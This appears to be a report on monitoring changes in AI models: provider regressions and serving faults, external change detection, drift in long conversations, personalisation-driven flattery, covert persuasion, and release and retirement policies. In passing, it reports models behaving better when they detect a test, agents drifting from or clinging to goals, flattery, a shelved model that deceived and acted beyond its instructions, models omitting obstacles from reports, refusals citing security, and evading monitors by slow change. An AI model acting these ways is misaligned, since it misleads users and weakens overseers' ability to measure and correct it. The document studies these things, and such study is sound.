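A fixed baseline can reveal a decline only in qualities that someone measured. OpenAI's scores could not reveal GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, for example, because no test measured it. Saving whole answers as well as scores lets a team check old answers for qualities it thinks of later.

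Changes in what users ask can also distort a monitor's results. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 95% of routine requests and 70% of difficult ones. If 20% of requests are difficult, its overall success rate is 90%. If that share rises to 40%, the rate falls to 85%, even though the assistant handles each kind of request as well as before. A fixed set of test questions avoids this false alarm, but it may understate a real decline. If success on difficult requests fell from 70% to 60%, the overall rate would drop by 2 points on a test with the original mix, but by 4 points on the requests users now make.

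Tests also become less useful over time. Questions and answers can leak into the training data for later versions, which may then score well on the test without doing better on similar new questions. A test that a model always passes cannot show further improvement, and questions written at launch may not cover features added later. A provider that keeps the original version can update the test and still use that version as the baseline, by running both it and the current version on the new questions.

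A model may also behave better when it detects a test than it does with users. Its scores could then stay level while its behaviour with users got worse. Making tests resemble real requests reduces the difference, as does scoring a sample of real conversations, though privacy rules may limit such sampling. Anyone who knows how a monitor works could also try to change a system slowly enough to avoid setting off its alarms.

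Providers can monitor a model's internal activity as well as its answers. To track a trait such as flattery, they compare the activity during flattering and neutral replies and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. They can then measure how strongly that pattern appears in later versions given the same requests. This might show a tendency before it becomes obvious in the answers. But someone has to choose the trait beforehand, and training can change how a model represents it, so a stable reading does not guarantee stable behaviour.

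### Why Anthropic's tests missed its serving faults

The faults in Anthropic's serving software in August and September 2025 show that a provider's tests can miss a decline in quality even when its causes are abrupt. The dates below come from a condensed copy of the company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | 4 September, fully in place by 18 September | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs |
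| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained syntax errors |
| Compiler | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The software sometimes ruled out the most probable next word |

All three faults were active from 26 August to 2 September. The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than average.

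Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not pick up the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so an answer could still pass. The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce. It appeared or disappeared with unrelated details, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints increased on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routing change made that day.

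A fault that affects only a small share of requests is also hard to detect in the overall success rate. Suppose the routing fault lowered the success rate of affected requests from 90% to 80%, an invented figure. When it affected 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would have fallen by only 0.08 percentage points. By the sample-size formula, detecting that drop would take about 2.2 million cases both before and after the change. Even at the 16% peak, it would take about 5,900. But if engineers had tested the wrongly used servers separately, about 200 cases from them and 200 from normal servers would have been enough.

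This is a reason to monitor each group of servers as well as the whole service. InfoQ notes that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, each of which needs its own checks. After the faults, the company said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users and develop tests that better distinguish working from broken software. The status page *Model output quality* (2025) shows that diagnosis was slow, as Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models only on 12 September, more than two weeks after the compiler fault began.

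Testing groups separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests ten groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The team can use a stricter level for each group, but then it needs more cases to detect the same change.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a similar division by type of task for companies that build on hosted models. They gave several Claude models 25 programming prompts, three to five times each. Database and login code stayed stable from model to model, while results on tasks that required data in a fixed format changed more. In one case, code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change to the provider's systems, but answers also varied between repeated runs, so one failure could easily be chance.

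### The Claude Code faults of 2026

Anthropic's tests also initially missed the Claude Code problems of March and April 2026, this time partly because the company was not always testing what customers were using. The bug that repeatedly cleared the model's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions.

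The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and employees' own use of the product. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Comparing scores with a fixed baseline could have helped only if the tests included a long pause, because the bug did not occur in a fresh session.

Anthropic discovered the harm from the 100-word limit on answers by removing lines from the system instructions one at a time. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions, and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

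### Detecting a change from outside

Customers and researchers can send a hosted model the same requests repeatedly and compare the results, even though they cannot inspect its weights. Cost makes this difficult. One project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

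Their cheaper method uses the probabilities that some providers return with each answer. The software sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens (words or word fragments) of the reply. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the software repeats the request and averages each token's log probability. It then measures how far the averages differ between two periods. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, it shuffles all the results into two random groups many times and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much as the two periods did.

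Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open-weight models, each with 58 altered versions. The changes included training the model briefly, adding random noise to its weights and removing some weights. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) in the table measures how well each method distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUC | Annual cost of hourly tests |
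|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The share of changes a monitor will catch in use depends on how many false alarms the tester accepts, so an AUC does not measure it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an hourly test of an unchanged model would produce about 88 false alarms a year. For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's results with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

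Chauvin and colleagues applied a detection rule with a rolling baseline to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach hosted models, for more than four months. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. It flagged none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Because the baseline is rolling, the rule could miss a change spread over many days, so the true rate may be higher. The researchers suggest CUSUM (cumulative sum) as a possible improvement.

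The method works only where providers return log probabilities, as 23% of reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter platform did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative, B3IT, that needs only the model's replies. It looks for prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied in probability. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but near a tie it can give either. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears.

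B3IT sends each of these prompts 50 times to establish a fixed baseline, then repeats five prompts three times each at every later test. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token in all three tries 25% of the time, so one prompt is not enough. This happens for all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time.

On an expanded set of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests that cost $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also used only model replies cost $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of extra training with an AUC of 0.87. In a broader search, 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one prompt suitable for B3IT.

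In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The other seven have no such direct confirmation. A fixed baseline should help B3IT catch a slow series of small updates. But once a tie has broken, that prompt gives little information about later changes, so testers have to find new prompts and record a new baseline.

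Other methods use more text or combine evidence over time. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of generated text from different dates and proposes that developers share the work through community-run observatories. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence from frequent tests, much as CUSUM does. The paper reports large differences in stability between providers that host nominally the same model.

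Quantization, which providers can use to save money by storing a model's weights less precisely, can be hard to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods reliably detected 8-bit versions of the Gemma and Mistral models, though the paper's own method was the best at detecting hidden system instructions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models usually had nearly the same benchmark scores as the originals. Even when average scores are similar, there can still be negative flips, where the changed model fails questions that the original answered correctly.

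A highly sensitive test can also detect changes that hardly matter to users. One of the 37 suspected changes probably came from a superficial change to how the software converted tokens to text. But a one-token test would miss a change that made replies shorter without affecting their first token. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their log-probability method as a cheap first check that prompts more thorough tests.

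Outside monitoring also depends on what providers allow. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This made one-token tests impossible there, although they still worked through OpenAI's own service. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

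## Drift during long conversations and long-term personalisation

Outside monitors usually send a hosted model short requests in new conversations, so they miss changes that develop only over extended use. A model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, but its behaviour can still change because its input changes.

### How behaviour changes without an update

Each time a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. If an assistant instructed to be frank softens one answer, that answer becomes an example of how to reply. The instructions also make up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a hypothesis that the conversation gradually outweighs them. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found evidence that drift also occurs because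 agents become more prone to repeating patterns from their own history as a run gets longer.

Stored memories can carry a change in an assistant's behaviour into later conversations. Suppose an assistant notes that a user likes encouragement. It encourages her more, she responds warmly, and it treats her response as further evidence that she likes encouragement.

The user may not notice the drift, because she is likely to compare each reply only with the one before it. It is uncertain how much this matters, since the main experiment on whether people overlook gradual misconduct failed to replicate.

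### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

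OpenAI soon announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It also built a test from long conversations in which its models were especially likely to fail. By October, its latest models were over 95% reliable on this test, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

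A further update dealt with danger that emerges gradually, as when a request seems harmless on its own but worrying in light of earlier messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. ChatGPT can now also carry short safety notes from one conversation to the next. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

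These results come from OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases. The company did not give the starting rates for the 2026 improvements, so those figures don't show how many unsafe responses remain.

### Instructions, personas and goals over long runs

In 2024, Li and colleagues had the model LLaMA-2-70B chat with itself and found that how well it followed instructions drifted significantly within eight rounds, according to a summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

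In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 newer models followed instructions in simulated 50-turn conversations. The instructions came from real chats and covered things such as style, format and length. Another model judged each reply.

| Instructions | Average fall in accuracy, first turn to last | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
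| Three, given together at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of adding instructions gradually, because those conversations began with only one instruction, which is easier to follow than three. But even once all three applied, accuracy was lower than when the user had given them together. A user who has added several preferences over a long conversation might therefore get better results by restating them all at once. Replacing an instruction with a new one restored accuracy to its initial level, but accuracy then fell faster.

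By contrast, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 14 models and found no detectable effect of conversation length between four and ten turns. Models broke early instructions no more often than recent ones. The number of instructions mattered more. For most models, the success rate with three instructions was only about a third of the rate with one. These conversations were shorter than SEQUOR's. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written the earlier replies, so most of the tested models had no mistakes of their own to build on.

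Other studies look at a model's persona, the character that its provider trains it to present. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 real sessions that people had donated, mostly of programming work with AI agents. The researchers copied each session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

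Ding and colleagues gave 23 models the same session of 1,242 turns. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3, with 3 for a fully assistant-like reply. After the session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after the meaningless text. In a later extension, the drop was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

The shift had usually appeared by the first measurement and did not grow afterwards, so it was closer to a single early change than to drift. Programming agents often condense a long session into a summary to save space, but this neither reliably reversed the shift nor made it worse. A short reminder of the intended behaviour restored the usual persona in nearly all the models tested.

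The size of the shift is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed even about its direction. In the 23-model comparison, every model continued a session that Claude had written, and a model may behave differently when continuing its own. Choosing Python is harmless in itself, but some models also wrote much longer answers after the real session, and some Anthropic models stopped following a simple format.

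The subject of a conversation also seems to affect drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured persona drift from the internal activity of three open-weight models and found it most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations were generally stable. This does not necessarily contradict Ding and colleagues, who measured answers to personal questions rather than internal activity during the coding itself. The therapy result is more worrying because people in distress may have long conversations of this kind.

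Drift can also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the word probabilities of three open-weight models diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. Over about ten turns, they described the divergence *D* with a simple equation:

change in *D* at the next turn = *a* + *b* × *D*

If *b* is negative, *D* settles at −*a*/*b*. For example, if *a* is 4 and *b* is −0.2, the plateau is 20. If *D* starts at 10, it rises to 12, then 13.6, and approaches 20 in ever smaller steps. Reminding the models of their goal lowered the estimated plateau, from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

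Behaviour may settle far from what the user wanted, so a plateau is not necessarily safe. Chance variation can also make *b* negative, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. Ten turns are weak evidence about a conversation of several hundred turns.

For agents that pursue a goal over many steps, the contents of the history can matter more than its length. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* found some drift in every agent it tested, in runs that could exceed 100,000 tokens. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news pressed it to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted towards reducing emissions, but newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely drifted.

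Many of the newer models drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. An agent that resists pressure when working alone may therefore continue another agent's mistakes.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had the agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch. An agent may therefore continue to behave as before if a provider edits its instructions during a long session.

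### Personalisation and flattery

Several studies have tested whether assistants flatter people more when given more information about them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without each person's history, and measured how often the replies failed to point out that the user had done something wrong.

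A short profile drawn from the history increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama agreed more when it had the full conversations. Even conversations unrelated to the user made Llama and Gemini more agreeable, so personal information was not the only cause.

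To separate flattery from justified agreement, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only cases in which a model agreed with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question increased this inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different invented user also increased it. Long analytical text reduced it slightly, so length alone does not seem to be the cause.

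The way a system stores memories can increase flattery. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more flattery with memory systems than when models read the earlier chats directly, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts facts for storage. Its proposed remedies include storing the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined whether training on people's ratings makes models flatter users, as OpenAI suspected after its April 2025 update. In three datasets in which people chose between two replies, they chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Ratings can therefore favour agreement, but they are unlikely to explain flattery on their own.

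These studies compare models with and without information about the user. They show that personalisation can increase flattery, but they do not show that flattery keeps growing as memories accumulate.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people, though only for five days. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had information from a survey, and a third's had neither.

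In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of these trends. Repeated use may therefore affect people even when the assistant does not adapt to them. But every group used a chatbot, and the topics changed daily, so the study cannot show how much of the change the chatbot itself caused.

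### Preferences that a system can change

In two of the groups that Akbulut and colleagues studied, people also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. If a chatbot caused this change and then adapted to its users' new preferences, it would be adapting to preferences it had helped to create. The methods assistants use to estimate preferences don't usually distinguish changes the assistant caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

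*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented user, Bob, to show why it matters that a system can change its user's preferences. The system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which scores 0. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The total score after three rounds of conspiracy theories depends on which of Bob's preferences count.

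| Preferences used for the ratings | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system that maximises the approval Bob gives at the time will change his preferences if it plans at least three rounds ahead. Bob's first reaction at least provides a warning. If the system led up to the conspiracy theories in steps small enough for him to accept, he might approve of every step, but that would not show that he would have accepted the conspiracy theories at the start.

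Judging influence by a user's starting preferences is not a good solution either, because people also change for legitimate reasons. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps following those preferences, it may prevent the change that therapy is meant to bring about. Teaching also aims to change what people think and value. The numbers in the table could be the same if Bob had been shown lessons that he disliked at first and later appreciated, instead of conspiracy theories. We can't tell from the calculation alone whether an influence is legitimate.

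A shorter planning horizon removes some incentives to influence users but not others. A system that plans only for the next round has no incentive to change Bob's preferences, but it may choose clickbait, which attracts people now and erodes their trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. One objective allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user might come to have. In Bob's case, that rules out everything except doing nothing.

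People help each other without having solved this problem, and Carroll and colleagues think AI systems may also be able to find acceptable compromises. They define influence relative to how a person's preferences would have changed without the system, so measuring it requires a comparison group. Neither the user's approval nor a change in her views is enough.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

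*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared hidden persuasion over eight weeks with open persuasion in a single conversation. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

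| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert arguments had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. The shift in attitudes was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but the one-point shift in support could be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time.

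This is evidence against a general claim that slow, hidden influence is stronger than open persuasion. The covert chatbot's effects did not build up into a large change, even though people knew it well, used it for weeks and often had no reason to suspect that it was arguing for something. The attempt was not entirely hidden, since people in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to feel that it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it.

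The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity does not fully explain the small effect, which was still only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the covert arguments because of the experiment.

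The covert and open conditions differed in the amount of persuasion as well as its speed. The median length of the passages about basic income was 54 words in each covert conversation that included them, and 212 words in the open one. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the time of measurement. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks, so an immediate measurement may overstate the lasting effect of a single conversation.

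The chatbot had the same instructions throughout, and its covert arguments did not gradually become stronger, so the experiment tested repeated persuasion rather than gradual change in its behaviour. The experiment also covered only one political issue over eight weeks, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Velez and colleagues note that training a model to persuade could have a larger effect than the instructions they used.

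The results may not apply to users' views of themselves, their relationships or the assistant. These subjects can come up much more often than basic income, especially for someone who confides in a chatbot every day. An assistant can also flatter the user in almost any reply, whatever the subject.

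## How providers release, announce and reverse changes

A provider decides when to release an update, who gets it first and whether to withdraw it, whereas nobody decides when an assistant will drift during a long conversation. Suppose a provider has built a new version of its model that typically answers in 100 words instead of 400. One customer, an online pharmacy, runs its chatbot on the model. The pharmacy needs every answer about a medicine to include the relevant warning, and shorter answers may leave it out.

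### Testing on the customer's own tasks

Before switching, the pharmacy can run a regression suite, a set of saved requests that it sends to both versions. For example, it could take 300 past questions and check each new answer for the warning. Microsoft recommends checking for new errors on tasks that a system used to do well. The provider's own tests can't replace this suite, because the provider doesn't know which sentences the pharmacy needs in its answers.

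Chishti and colleagues propose a framework for using such tests to decide whether to adopt an update. The company first writes a "production contract", a list of things the model must do, with a measurable threshold for each. It then sorts its test requests into risk categories by what would go wrong if the model failed, and scores each category separately. Finally, a "compatibility gate" compares the scores with the thresholds. If any score falls short, the company holds the update back for review. It can then rewrite its prompts, change how it uses the output or fall back on another model, and test again.

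Their example is a company that uses a model to write software.

| Risk category | What the tests check | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Database code | Whether the code works | Over 95%, plus some tests it must always pass |
| Structured data | Whether the format is valid | 100% |
| Security | Whether the code has security faults | No faults |

Each category needs its own score because a gain in one can hide a loss in another when only the total is checked. Suppose each category has 100 tests, and an update raises the database score from 95 to 99 but lowers the format score from 100 to 97. The total rises from 295 to 296, but the gate still blocks the update because the format score fell.

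In a trial with Claude models, Chishti and colleagues' tests found changes that could stop a customer's software from working. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and several models returned empty data, citing security concerns, where Haiku 3.5 had filled it in. The trial did not test whether a gate would block the right updates. The researchers ran the prompts by hand on Claude's website, set the thresholds by intuition and did not measure how often a gate would block a harmless update.

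Strict thresholds can easily reject a reliable model. A model that gets the format right 99.5% of the time has about a 63% chance of failing at least one of 200 independent tests. Passing every test doesn't prove a model is safe either. If a pharmacy tests 300 answers and all of them include the required warning, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of answers lack it. With 10,000 such questions a month, almost 100 answers could still lack the warning.

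Customers also now have less control over the randomness of answers, so they need to repeat their tests. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the latest version of its programming interface (API) for customers' software no longer accepts the settings that control randomness. Google deprecated the same settings in July 2026. Customers can lose their testing tools too. OpenAI scheduled its hosted testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move to another tool.

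A gate can block an update only if the customer can refuse it. If the provider changes its serving software without changing the model name, the pharmacy may detect the problem in its tests, but it has no earlier version to stay on.

### Stopping a release

Providers can withhold a model on the basis of their own checks. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond its instructions without checking back.

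*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the cancelled model as a likely major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. An agent that rarely checks back may finish more tasks, so a decision based on ability alone might have favoured releasing the model.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, even though some testers were uneasy about it. Because GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped before release, no outside user had to adjust to it and then back. But staff can use a model that is never released, and Jain said development has to be safe inside the company too.

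The decision applied to one model rather than a whole generation. GPT-6.1 Sol was available to developers by 8 October, according to OpenAI's changelog. OpenAI also did not block every regression in honesty. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, although the model left obstacles unmentioned more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests.

### Trials and staged rollouts

If the shorter version passes its tests, the provider can run what engineers call a shadow test, trying the new version on current requests without showing anyone its answers. This can reveal missing warnings on questions the saved tests don't cover, but not how people react to shorter answers. Shadow tests suit chatbots better than agents, because a new version of an agent that repeated an attempt to book a flight or delete a file would have real effects.

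Providers next test the change on a small share of users. This shows how users react at first, but a short trial can miss problems that take weeks to appear, such as irritation with flattery or growing dependence on the assistant. Users who volunteer for a trial may also be more tolerant of change than others.

A staged rollout limits how many people a fault can affect before the provider stops it. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions about medicines a day, the new version omits a necessary warning from 2% of its answers, and the provider takes three days to notice. In that time, 6,000 answers would lack the warning if everyone had the new version, compared with about 60 if only 1% of users had it.

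The same limit makes rare faults harder to find. With 1% of users, the new version answers 3,000 of these questions in three days. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing at least once in that time, but after full release it would appear about ten times a day.

While both versions are in use, the provider can compare them over the same period to separate the effects of the update from changes in what people ask. To keep comparing after the rollout, it has to leave a small group on the old version. It should assign versions by user or customer, not by request. Otherwise the pharmacy's chatbot could give a long answer to one question and a short answer to the next.

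### Notice and version names

Notice of an update gives customers time to test it and tells users what to expect. It doesn't help people who don't read it, and those who do may not learn what matters to them. Chishti and colleagues point out that release notes describe general improvements rather than effects on a particular customer's formats or rules.

Version pinning gives customers more control over when they switch, because they can stay on the old version while they test the new one. OpenAI said in 2023 that it allowed pinning because performance on some tasks might get worse even when most measures improved, according to a passage quoted in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on its developer forum.

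Pinning lasts only until the provider retires the version. The table compares the promises of OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's rules for its Gemini API and with recent cases.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a fixed version | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | gemini-3.5-flash |
| Promised minimum notice of retirement | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days | 2 weeks for previews |
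| Notice in a recent case | GPT-4o: 3 months | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days |
| What happens to later requests | They fail | They fail | In several recent cases, they go to a newer model |

OpenAI says it may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Its schedule lists three months' notice for GPT-4o, half the minimum for most models, with no reason given. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, more than the company promises now. Anthropic still gives each new model an earliest retirement date, about a year after release.

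Providers design some model names to point to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to a recent ChatGPT model, and the company updated it on 7 October and 24 November 2026. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use. In *Feature Request*, another thread on the OpenAI forum, developers asked for a dated version of the chat model so that they could reproduce published results. Google also points its "latest" names to a new model with each release, after giving two weeks' notice by email.

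Google has changed the models behind some of its fixed names. Its documentation says that stable models "usually don't change" and gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example. But since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. In the relevance-grading test by Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 3.8 Flash wrongly graded about 5% of the items that 3.7 Flash had graded correctly.

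These redirections can come soon after a model's release. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, Google will redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026. That is nine weeks after Argon's release and two weeks after Google announced the change. Google warns that Carbon may reason for longer on complex tasks, which can make answers slower and more expensive.

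Redirecting requests keeps customers' software running. An error would stop the pharmacy's chatbot at once, but the pharmacy could not overlook it. If the pharmacy misses the notice of a redirection, the change is effectively silent, and the chatbot may give worse answers for weeks before anyone investigates. Google's policy varies across its services. On its cloud platform, Google blocks new access to a model a month before retirement, and requests made after retirement typically return an error.

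### The consumer app

People who use a provider's own app usually get less time with an old model than customers who use the API.

| Model | Removed from the app | Removed from the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 (scheduled) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 May 2026 | 30 November 2026 |

The app date for Sonnet 4.5 comes from Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*. Organisations sometimes get more time than individual users. For example, OpenAI lets Enterprise and Edu customers switch on certain older models for a limited transition period.

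Providers don't always tell app users about updates either. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, the Gemini app gave no sign of the change, according to 9to5Google. OpenAI did announce a change in January 2026, when it edited ChatGPT's system instructions to make the default personality more conversational. It noted that users could still choose a different style and adjust qualities such as warmth and emoji use.

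These controls let users undo only the parts of a change that have a setting. If a new model follows instructions less carefully, turning up its warmth won't fix that. The same setting may also produce different behaviour in different models.

Memory can make a change of model less disruptive. OpenAI tells users that their earlier conversations, including what they have said about their interests and goals, can carry over to newer models. Users then don't have to explain everything again, although the new model may interpret the same information differently. ChatGPT users can correct a wrong inference about their preferences by deleting individual memories or turning memory off.

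### The case against pinning and long notice

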